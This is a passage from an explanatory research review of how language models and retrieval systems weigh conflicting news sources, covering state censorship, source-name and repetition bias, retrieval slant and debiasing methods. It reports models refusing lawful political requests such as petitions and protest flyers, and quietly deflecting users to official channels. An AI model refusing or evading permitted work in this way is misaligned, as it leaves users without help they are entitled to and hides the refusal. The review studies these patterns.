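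Retrieving articles from every claimant reduced the bias for all four models and made their answers more consistent across languages. This is some support for consulting every side. But the answers did not become more accurate, at least as measured by how often the English answer agreed with Wikipedia.

| What the models searched | Agreement with Wikipedia rose | No clear change | Agreement fell |
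|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (8 settings) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| State media (16 settings) | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The largest falls came when the models read all the claimants' articles together. The comparison is unfair to state media, though, because a model that has just read Wikipedia will agree with it more often. At least one of the claimants would also dispute Wikipedia's answer. The finding about consistency doesn't depend on Wikipedia, but a model can be consistent by giving the same wrong answer in every language. All four models are now old, and Li and colleagues leave testing newer ones to later work.

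### Models built under state regulation

A government can also regulate the companies that build models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, with each question asked 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

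Some of the answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. A user who didn't know the name would have had no sign that anything was missing.

The Chinese models refused somewhat less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If training text alone explained the refusals, the Chinese models should have refused much less in English. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. These results suggest that the companies restrict certain subjects on purpose, although Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation is the cause.

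*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, which kept the model and the request the same and changed only the place. The requests were for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place, so general caution about politics does not fully explain the refusals. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the models avoided the request without openly refusing in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. For example, they referred the user to official channels, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed.

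Four American models in the same study refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Meta's Oversight Board found a similar pattern in ten models, most of them American. They refused 34% of requests for material criticising the authorities in five countries that punish such criticism, compared with 14% for five freer countries. The board sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive countries' laws don't apply.

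Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. An assistant that helped the government make its case but refused to help the demonstrators in the square make theirs would not be treating the two sides equally, although refusing to write a flyer is different from answering a factual question wrongly.

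### When the assistant starts out tilted

In the earlier calculations, the user started at even odds that the police had fired first. A model may start from a different probability because of its training text. Suppose it starts at 30% when a user asks in the country's own language and at 60% in English (the numbers are invented). The next table applies the likelihood ratios from the interests view to both starting points.

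| What the assistant has read | Asked in the country's language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 60% |
| Opposition TV's accusation and State Television's denial | 34% | 65% |
| Opposition TV's accusation and State Television's admission | 93% | 98% |

Strong evidence nearly removes the difference that the language of a question makes to the answer, but weak evidence does not reduce it. Most evidence from partisan outlets is weak, so the language of the question could affect the answer more than anything the outlets reported.

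Neither starting point is neutral, since English-language news also has gaps, such as American newspapers' lighter coverage of abuses by allied governments. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat what it learned in training as an outside check on the four outlets. If State Television's story matches what the model learned, both may have come from the same government script. Counting the match as confirmation would then be like counting a copied report twice.

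Asking the same question in a second language is an easy way to check whether the answer depends on the language. If it does, the assistant should tell the user and show which sources each answer relied on, because averaging the two answers would hide the disagreement.

Searching in a second language can also add accounts that the first lacked, but English is not always the best choice. Li and colleagues compared state-controlled media from Russia and Ukraine. In English, they had 215,984 articles from Russian outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. They sorted the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, and more than 1,100 of those contained facts only from Russian outlets. In the two countries' own languages, the numbers were much closer, with 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones, and 236 of the 247 topics contained facts from both sides. An assistant that searched this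 collection in English would often read that Crimea "rejoined" Russia and only occasionally that Russia annexed it. Searching in Russian and Ukrainian would give it a more even mix of the two governments' accounts.

Searching in another language helps less where both sides use the same one. Yemen's rival administrations both publish in Arabic, so an assistant has to search for each side's outlets by name.

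## Whether models respond to evidence or to names and repetition

After an assistant finds all four reports on the square, its model still has to weigh them. The ranking view and the interests view both depend on the model using information about sources well. Researchers have tested whether models do this by changing the name attached to a statement, or how often the statement appears, without changing its content.

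### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, organisations and places, so the models couldn't know the answers from their training. For example, two tables might give different headquarters for the same company. The researchers also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals.

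The test measures source preference, a model's tendency to believe a statement more because of who supposedly made it. The model first chooses between tables A and B without any sources. It then chooses again with a source named on each table, and the researchers compare the probability it gives to A:

preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources).

If a model gives A 50% at first and 62% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

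Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Overall, government ranked first, newspapers second and individuals last. Models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

That ranking would be a problem in the square, where the government is a party to the dispute. A model that applied it would give the interior ministry's statement more weight than a newspaper's report or a witness's post. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that institutions "can be captured and lobbied", and they don't recommend that models follow the ranking. Their test also doesn't show that models would trust a ministry about its own police. The researchers used facts such as birth dates and chose agencies suited to them. For facts about a person, for example, they chose a civil registry, which it is sensible to trust about a birth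 date.

The models had no good way to tell which table was right, so they should often have declined to answer. When the researchers showed the sources and added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 4%, and only one gave it a probability above 50%. Models like these would probably name a side if a user asked who fired first.

### Repetition

The researchers then set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

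| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 34 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30 points | Social media |
| One table, credited to two users | 6 points | Government |

Naming a second user barely affected the models, but printing one user's table twice reversed their preference. This is close to the opposite of what they should do, because a second user can add evidence that a repeated table can't. Repetition swayed the models even when the table had no source.

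A search system could easily create the same situation. If State Television and fifty local websites all run the same dispatch from the State News Agency, several of the passages that reach the model may be copies of it. But the test used exact copies, and rewritten versions of a story might have a weaker effect.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and to ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. They trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to answer a prompt containing a repeated table the way the original model answered the same prompt without the repetition. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source's claim conflicted with a claim that had no source, and by 78.3% when it conflicted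 with a claim from social media users.

The training preserves the model's existing preferences, good or bad. The small model's preference for government over social media users even grew, from 3.4 to 9.1 points. A developer who used this method on an assistant would make it less swayed by repetition, but might also make it favor government sources more.

### The outlet's name and the article's text

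With real outlets, a model may also react to a name it knows. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions about news from 2024. Each question came with two articles on the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. They scored the models' citations as

(*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *R*),

where *L* and *R* are the numbers of citations to each side. The scores ranged from 5% to 11% in favour of the left. A score of 10% means 55 citations to left-leaning outlets for every 45 to right-leaning ones.

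Most of this lean disappeared when the researchers removed the outlets' names, and it almost reversed when they labelled each article with the name of an outlet from the other side. The models were also much better at identifying an article's political side from the outlet's name than from the text. GPT-4o was right 99.8% of the time when given only the name and 64% of the time when given only the text, where guessing would score 50%.

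Removing source names would therefore reduce the lean, but Dai and colleagues reject this solution because names also help separate reputable journalism from unverified sources. Removing names would be an even bigger problem for the interests view, because a model can't distinguish an admission from an accusation without the source's name.

A larger test gave similar results. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues had 12 models choose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 events. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and a right-leaning article was chosen more often when it carried one of those outlets' names, with its text unchanged. The models weren't necessarily wrong to favour these outlets, which may be more accurate.

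Models don't always recognise a familiar outlet. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its full name, but in only 53% when given its X handle. A model could also favour an impostor because its name resembles a trusted outlet's, or apply what it had learned about one of Yemen's two SABA agencies to the other.

### How a model comes to favour a source

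*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, strongly preferred some sites over others when they searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The study looked at pairs in which the better item met one more of the user's requirements than the worse one, and the model selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so only 2% of the time.

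They also showed how training can produce such a preference. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. In one version, one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the examples. The trained models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. When that shop's name was on the better product in half the examples, the models chose it about half the time.

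News training could have the same effect, though this experiment didn't test it. If most of the answers developers rewarded relied on a certain newspaper because it was usually right, the model might learn to favour it even on subjects where it was no better than its rivals. This resembles the mistake of applying State Television's overall accuracy of 86% to its stories about the police.

Preferences were stronger when information was missing. If a product page didn't give a price, the models sometimes assumed that a shop they favoured would be cheap. Adding the same price to both pages weakened the preference in all five models that Song and colleagues tested this way. Similarly, a model might rely more on an outlet's name if the article doesn't explain how the reporter learned what happened.

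### How well models rate outlets

A preference for certain outlets would be useful if it followed their reliability. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested whether it does, using 13 models, including GPT-5, and 132 real news sites. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as a country's pupil-teacher ratio in a given year. Then they told it that a named site gave a different figure and measured how far it changed its answer.

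A model that used sources well would change its answer more for reliable sites. In comparisons between a more reliable site and a less reliable one, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time. The size of the change barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models were better at recognising claims that were closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

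This task differs from those in other tests where names had large effects, so the results may not conflict. Models may use a name to choose which of two similar articles to cite, yet hardly use it when deciding whether to change their own answer, and an assistant has to make both kinds of decision.

The models had more information about the sites than they used in their answers. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a score that combined several expert ratings. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but still only 0.09 with the expert scores. Asking for a rating first made the models more consistent, but only slightly better at following the experts.

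The expert ratings have limits too. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares models' views of eight news brands with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check. It treats agreement as a match with one professional standard, not as proof that an outlet is reliable, and describes that standard as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

Asking a model what it thinks of an outlet is also a poor way to predict its behavior. Schuster and colleagues compared the models' stated and actual preferences in 195 cases. The two usually agreed, but in 38 cases a model had a significant preference for one source when asked directly and for the other when it had to choose between facts.

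There is less evidence from outside the United States, and it is not encouraging. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues studied were far more accurate about countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, than about other countries. They also made better use of outside claims on question sets where they already knew more. An assistant may therefore handle sources worst in the countries where it most needs them. Language may also matter. Turkish verbs can take an ending that shows whether the speaker saw an event or only heard about it. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Karakaş and Şimşek used these endings to test the effect of a source's credibility. The effect was stable in people but unstable and often reversed in models.

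### Tests on newer models

Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a one-letter or one-digit answer, so the models never reasoned step by step or explained a choice. A current model that reasons before it answers might detect that two tables are identical, or check how a source could know what it claims. Forced choices between invented facts can't show whether a model would do either, or what it would write in a full answer to a user.

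*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) comes closer to this question, although it also uses invented scenarios. The researchers tell a model how often each of two disagreeing sources was right in the past. They ask which source has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which statement the model supports. They then swap the two records. A model that relied entirely on the records would change sides every time. They also vary whether reports rest on independent evidence or on the same original observation.

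| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify the source with the better record, but they differed in how much they used that information. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the records, while GPT-6 Sol always followed them. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to whether sources were independent, perhaps because the records had already settled its choice. GPT-5.4 relied mostly on independence and little on the records, so it might discount an opposition website that had copied Opposition TV. Two current assistants could therefore weigh the same four reports very differently, which makes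 it hard to generalize about how AI models treat sources.

Models seem to use a source's accuracy more readily when the prompt states it than when they must recall the source's reputation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rose and everything else stayed the same. A developer could therefore include an outlet's accuracy record next to its article, if someone has measured it.

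Even then, the model may give the record the wrong weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tests models on questions with four possible answers, where a source hints at one of them. If the source is right with probability *r*, and its wrong hints are spread evenly over the other three answers, the hint has a likelihood ratio of

*r* / [(1 − *r*) / 3] = 3*r* / (1 − *r*).

A source that is right 70% of the time has a ratio of 7. One that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing and has a ratio of 1, so the model should ignore it. At 10% the ratio is one third, so the hint should make the answer it suggests less likely. But the two models in this test, from the Qwen and Gemma families, moved towards the hint on average even when its stated accuracy was 25% or lower. A model that does this would move towards State Television's story even when told that the station was usually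 wrong about the police.

Specific instructions have worked better than general ones. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, but this had little effect. Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased citations, which usually made the lean worse. Zhang and colleagues gave two Qwen models a principle for weighing evidence, and swapping the records then had an effect 39 and 47 points larger than when the models received only an organised list of the facts. A smaller Qwen model did not respond this way, so a developer would have to test such an instruction on each model.

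### Motives and admissions

The interests view requires a model to consider why a source makes a claim. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models do this, using short stories in which someone recommends a product. They varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker would earn, from nothing to $1,000. They compared the models' answers with a formula for how much a rational listener should trust each speaker.

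The answers of four leading models that didn't reason step by step, such as GPT-4o, correlated with the formula at 0.79 to 0.91. Three early reasoning models did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72. When the researchers replaced the stories with 300 real advertising segments from YouTube videos, correlations for the three models they tested fell below 0.2. Telling the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31.

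A news article is more like the advertisements than the stories, because it is long and rarely states what its publisher has to gain. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. For now, the results suggest that an assistant should be told an outlet's interests in plain words, such as "this station belongs to the government whose police are accused", instead of having to infer them.

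No study seems to have directly tested whether models give extra weight to admissions against interest. The closest evidence is in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), which asked models to rate the strength of political arguments and varied who had supposedly made them. Several concerned Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping the limit 0.65 out of 1 when it had no named source, but 0.60 when it came from a leader of the Social Democrats, because the position didn't fit her party. In another, the rating of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it came from Christian Lindner, who is known for defending the limit. The model's reasoning was that the economic problems must be severe if even he had changed his mind.

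The same model treated an unexpected position as suspicious in one case and as convincing in another. Either response can be reasonable. Even a small chance that an admission is fake greatly reduces its value, and these attributions were fake because the researcher had assigned them. But doubts about who made an argument shouldn't change a score for its strength. The source matters much more for a factual report that nobody can check.

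Loi then ran a larger study, requesting each rating in a separate conversation. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it came from College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument 0.74 from CODEPINK and 0.72 from College Republicans. The effect of the source therefore depended on the argument. But the study didn't include ratings without a source, so it can't show whether the model marked CODEPINK down for an unexpected argument or marked College Republicans up for an expected one.

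*BayesBench* (2026) includes one case about personal conduct, in which a brewery worker takes damaged stock home despite a ban and then admits his guilt. The larger of two Llama models ended up confident that he was in the wrong, while the smaller one kept judging in his favor. One example can't show how often this happens.

A researcher could easily build a direct test for news by showing a model State Television's denial in one conversation and its admission in another. With the probabilities from the interests view, a user who starts at 50% should move only to 45% after the denial, but to 95% after the admission. The test needs both reports because a model that simply trusted government sources would also believe the admission.

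## Whether combining opposed articles removes their slant

In the earlier example of ten clues about the shooting, a user who watched both State Television and Opposition TV reached the right estimate because they saw every clue, but a user who asks an assistant sees only the clues in its answer. The search system picks a few articles, the model picks a few facts from them, and either step can favour one side. In Li and colleagues' test on disputed territories, retrieving every claimant's articles made answers more consistent across languages but no more accurate.

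### Slanted questions fetch slanted articles

Many search systems use an embedder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system then fetches the articles whose numbers are closest to the query's. A query's political slant is part of its meaning, so the slant can affect which articles the system fetches.

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, measured this with about 17,000 American news articles, including equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. They used a model to write 3,723 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair on the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, about a proposed minimum wage of $10.10, the left-leaning question asked how it would benefit low-income workers and the right-leaning one asked what it would cost in jobs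 and small businesses. The researchers scored the top ten results for each question as

lean = (*R* − *L*) / 10,

where *R* and *L* are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles.

All six search systems tested, five that use embedders and one that matches words, returned results that leaned the same way as the question. The average gap in score between the two questions in a pair was 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so the smallest gap amounts to one such replacement in about every nine searches and the largest to one in every four or five. Real questions from two Reddit forums, one for asking liberals and one for asking conservatives, showed the same tendency.

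This effect is small, and differences in vocabulary didn't explain it in the paired questions. In the case of the square, a user who asks why the police fired on marchers may get slightly more of Opposition TV's coverage than one who asks why rioters attacked the police. An assistant could search with both versions of the question and pool the results.

### Correcting the lean of the search system

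A neutral search system doesn't guarantee a neutral answer, because the model has a lean of its own. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), Kim, Springer and colleagues studied how the two combine. They gave models political questions with one liberal and one conservative answer to choose from, and scored the results from −1 (always liberal) to 1 (always conservative). Their formula for the whole system is

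*R* = *s* × *E* + *L* + *ε*.

Here *E* is the lean of the documents the embedder fetches, *L* is the model's lean without any documents, and *s* is how strongly the answers respond to the embedder. *ε* covers everything else, such as how relevant the documents are.

The ordinary embedder had a lean of −0.43. The researchers trained other embedders to favour conservative documents by different amounts and connected 20 of them to each model. The system's lean changed roughly linearly with the embedder's.

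| Model | Lean without documents | Lean with the ordinary embedder | Embedder lean that makes the system neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

For most of the models, the embedder had to lean the opposite way to make the system neutral. How far it had to lean varied widely, even between models that started with almost the same lean. The figures for Llama 8B imply that *s* is about 0.6 and that a perfectly neutral embedder would give a system lean of about −0.24. Without *ε*, the formula would predict −0.85. A developer therefore has to measure the system's lean rather than calculate it from the parts.

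This experiment used only one document per question, so it shows how far a single document can move a model, not how a model combines several. It also defined "neutral" as choosing the liberal answer half the time. That may be a reasonable aim for questions about the minimum wage, but an assistant that blamed the police for half of all shootings would be accurate only if the police had started half of them.

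### Which facts survive in the answer

Lai and colleagues built PoliFrameQA, a benchmark that gives the model one left-leaning, one center and one right-leaning article on the same story instead of having it search. It has 1,907 questions and 5,721 articles. GPT-4o mini wrote each question to be answerable from any one of the three articles, and the researchers discarded stories where it wasn't. They also had GPT-4o mini answer each question from each article alone, and a second model split those answers into about 71,400 short facts.

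The facts fall into three groups:

- About 47,000 are shared, which means that at least two of the three accounts contain them.
- About 19,200 appear in only one account but are neutral.
- About 5,200 appear in only one account and are biased, which means that including them could sway how a reader sees the story.

For example, State Television alone might mention, accurately, that one of the dead demonstrators had a criminal record.

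People often disagree about which facts are biased. In a sample of 594 facts, each labelled by five of ten annotators, agreement was 0.46 on one version of kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That version assumes that people guessing would choose each label half the time, so 0.46 means that two annotators agreed about 73% of the time. But about 74% of the votes were "not biased", and people voting at random in those proportions would agree about 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). A version of kappa that allows for this gives 0.29.

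Lai and colleagues then automated the labelling. On facts held back for testing, the automatic labels agreed with the annotators' majority at a kappa of 0.45. A single annotator agreed with the majority of the other four at about 0.35. The labels are good enough to compare models on thousands of facts, but not to decide whether a particular fact is biased.

The benchmark scores each answer with two main measures:

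coverage = unbiased facts in the answer / all unbiased facts in the three accounts

bias ratio = biased facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

Suppose the accounts of the shooting contain 20 unbiased facts and four biased ones, two from each camp. An answer with ten of the unbiased facts and two of the biased ones has a coverage of 10/20, or 50%, and a bias ratio of 2/12, or 17%. A third measure, selective bias, is the share of one camp's biased facts that appear in the answer. It would be 50% for each camp if the answer included one biased fact from each, but 100% for State Television's camp and 0% for the other if both came from State Television.

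Models that read all three articles still repeated biased facts. Llama 2 7B had the lowest bias ratio of the first five models, at 7.6%, but its answers repeated 55% of the left's biased facts, 57% of the center's and 60% of the right's. It also had the lowest coverage, so its low ratio came mostly from including fewer facts. GPT-4o mini had the highest coverage, 58.7%, and the highest bias ratio, but its coverage is hard to compare with the others' because it wrote the reference answers.

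Lai and colleagues also report that the other four models repeated the right's biased facts more often than the center's, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The confidence interval for this gap includes zero for every model, so the test doesn't show that any of them favors the right. The pattern also didn't hold on a smaller set of 500 questions, and several newer models repeated the center's biased facts most often.

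It is harder to tell whether the opposed slants cancelled, because the benchmark doesn't measure what readers conclude. If an answer repeats the left's and the right's biased facts about equally, a reader may still end up with a fair view of the story, as the user with all ten clues did. A low bias ratio also isn't always desirable. Suppose only State Television reports that a police officer died. Annotators might well label that fact biased, because it appears in one account and could change how a reader sees the shooting, but a user who wants to know who fired first needs it.

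### Size, age and attempts at a fix

Larger and newer models did no better on the 500 questions.

| Model | Year | Coverage | Bias ratio | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 44.7% | 7.9% | 125 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 35.9% | 11.8% | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 37.9% | 12.0% | 75 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2024 | 54.0% | 10.0% | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 38.7% | 11.5% | 73 |
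| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 37.3% | 9.0% | 97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 37.8% | 10.0% | 85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 35.0% | 10.0% | 93 |

The newer models' coverage is lower partly because they write shorter answers and paraphrase more. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, the larger model repeated more of every side's biased facts than the smaller one. All six differences were increases, though most were about as large as the margin of error. The largest model had 72 billion parameters and the newest came out in 2025, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

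The researchers then tried four ways of reducing bias. One prompt defined left, center and right reporting and asked for balance, while another only asked for neutrality. The other two methods used pairs of answers, one more biased than the other, to train the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs to train a separate model that scores answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the original model on them directly.

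| Method | Llama 2 7B: coverage | Llama 2 7B: bias ratio | Qwen2 7B: coverage | Qwen2 7B: bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 7.9% | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| Prompt with definitions | 43.7% | 7.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Prompt for neutrality | 43.7% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 6.7% |
| RLHF | 40.4% | 6.4% | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 20.6% | 2.4% |

Every method lowered coverage along with the bias ratio. DPO reduced bias the most, but the resulting answers left out more than three quarters of the unbiased facts. Lai and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly make models include less information overall, instead of training them to leave out the biased facts specifically.

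After DPO, both models covered less and repeated a larger share of each side's biased facts, yet their bias ratios were much lower. These results are hard to reconcile, because covering less and repeating more biased facts should raise the ratio. The fall in coverage is therefore firmer evidence against DPO than the per-side scores are.

### Milder wording, same facts

A much larger test, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), found that AI summaries do reduce slant, at least when they cover a single article. It used 41,331 summaries that tools in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet produced from 13,777 American news articles. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, while 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one.

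The tools didn't treat both sides alike. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. All three tools toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how the original articles expressed praise and criticism, in which case it would not show that the tools favour Democrats.

These results are compatible with PoliFrameQA's because the two studies measured different things. Xia and colleagues rated framing, tone and evaluative language, while Lai and colleagues tracked which facts remained. A summary can replace "thugs" with "demonstrators" and still leave out everything State Television left out. Even in their wording, about 70% of the slanted articles kept their slant.

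Milder wording could also make a one-sided account more persuasive. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used an OpenAI model to replace emotionally charged words in headlines and subheadings from MSNBC's opinion section, keeping the facts and the viewpoint. It found that this kind of rewording made people more receptive to news from the other side. That is welcome if the story is fair, but a reader who would have distrusted State Television's tone might accept the same selection of facts in an assistant's calm prose.

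### Misleading and one-sided documents

Adding documents can also make a model less accurate than it would be without them. In *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), Zeng, Gupta and colleagues introduced RAGuard, a set of 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, all rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They collected 16,331 Reddit posts related to the claims and had GPT-4 judge each claim from one post at a time. They called a post misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. By that test, 11% of the posts were misleading, 16% were helpful and the rest were irrelevant.

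Without any posts, five models from 2024 or earlier judged 61% to 75% of the claims correctly. When a search system supplied posts, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 5.9 percentage points for all five, even though the prompt included a warning that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. When given only a misleading post, the models were right 28% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

That last figure exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had selected posts that had already misled a model. The smaller drop with ordinary search is more informative. Retrieving five posts instead of one raised the chance of including a misleading post from 21% to 45%, but accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. The models' training data may also have covered many of these claims, so the posts often added little. Training data would not cover a shooting that happened last week, so a model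 would have to rely on the posts it retrieved.

When one side controls the entire press, every available document may come from that side. Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, using 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19, some of which promoted disputed treatments such as hydroxychloroquine. They sorted the articles into opposing groups based on which words tended to occur together, then let four older models retrieve from only one group at a time. In 41 of 48 comparisons, the models' answers with retrieval were more similar to that group's texts than their answers without retrieval were.

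Much of this was to be expected, because the prompt told the models to use only the retrieved text. An answer can also resemble an article without agreeing with it, since one that rejects hydroxychloroquine shares many words with an article promoting it. But the seven exceptions matter too, because on some topics the models' answers without retrieval were already as close to the articles as their answers with it. Comparing the two answers would not have revealed that the documents came from one side.

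### Checking an answer for conflicts

Liu and colleagues used ConflictScore to measure how often answers made claims that some documents contradicted, and found that prompts asking for balance barely changed the rate. This may be partly due to how the measure works. If the scoring model splits "State outlets blame the crowd, and opposition outlets blame the police" into two claims, some documents contradict each one, so an answer that carefully attributes each account can score worse.

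Telling the model about specific conflicts worked better. Liu and colleagues had four models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with ten search results per question. They ran ConflictScore on each answer, showed the model the conflicts ConflictScore found, and asked for a new answer. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. Telling the models to pay attention to the evidence, without listing the conflicts, helped less with every model.

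Most of the changes were corrections. On the questions with conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed about 3% of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. One of the models tested, for example, correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, but switched to a wrong answer because several documents stated that chewing it is illegal too. A government with many outlets could mislead an assistant in the same way.

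### Reading each article separately

The best results for covering every side come from a method that doesn't put all the articles in one prompt. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, worked on questions such as "Is law school worth it?", with about ten documents arguing for different answers. When GPT-4 read all the documents at once, it often ignored some of them. Their method works like this:

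1. A model plans a few topics for the answer, such as cost and job prospects.
2. For each topic, it chooses the relevant documents and writes a separate question for each one.
3. It puts each question to its document alone and notes what that document offers for "yes" and for "no".
4. It collects these notes in an outline, with the source of each one, and writes the answer from the outline.

On one set of debate questions, answers with three topics cited 87% of the documents, compared with 59% when GPT-4 read everything in one prompt. The difference was larger within each paragraph, where the figures were 61% and 28%. Summarizing each document separately and then merging the summaries reached 79% overall but only 36% per paragraph, so the outline and the tailored questions also increased coverage. In a test, 76 people rated the balance of the paragraphs at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8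 for the single prompt, and found the full answers about equally readable.

Balepur and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the method. When one prompt handled all the documents together, the share of documents that reached the outline fell from 78% to 46% on the same questions. No other change they tried reduced that share nearly as much.

These figures count citations, not biased facts, so an answer could cite every document and still repeat the slanted details in each. Lai and colleagues didn't include the method in their tests on PoliFrameQA. The method also treats "yes" and "no" as equally valid, which is wrong for a question about who fired first. An assistant that aimed for equal citations would again report both sides without a verdict.

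The outline is probably more useful than the balanced summary in the example of the square. It would list the officer's death under State Television and the witnesses' accounts under Opposition TV, so the assistant could consider who reported each fact when deciding how much weight to give it. It would also show which facts only one outlet had reported, so the assistant could search for those specifically. But if every document got its own turn, fifty local websites that had copied the State News Agency would get fifty turns, so the developer needs to group copies before the outline begins.

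## What deployed assistants cite and disclose

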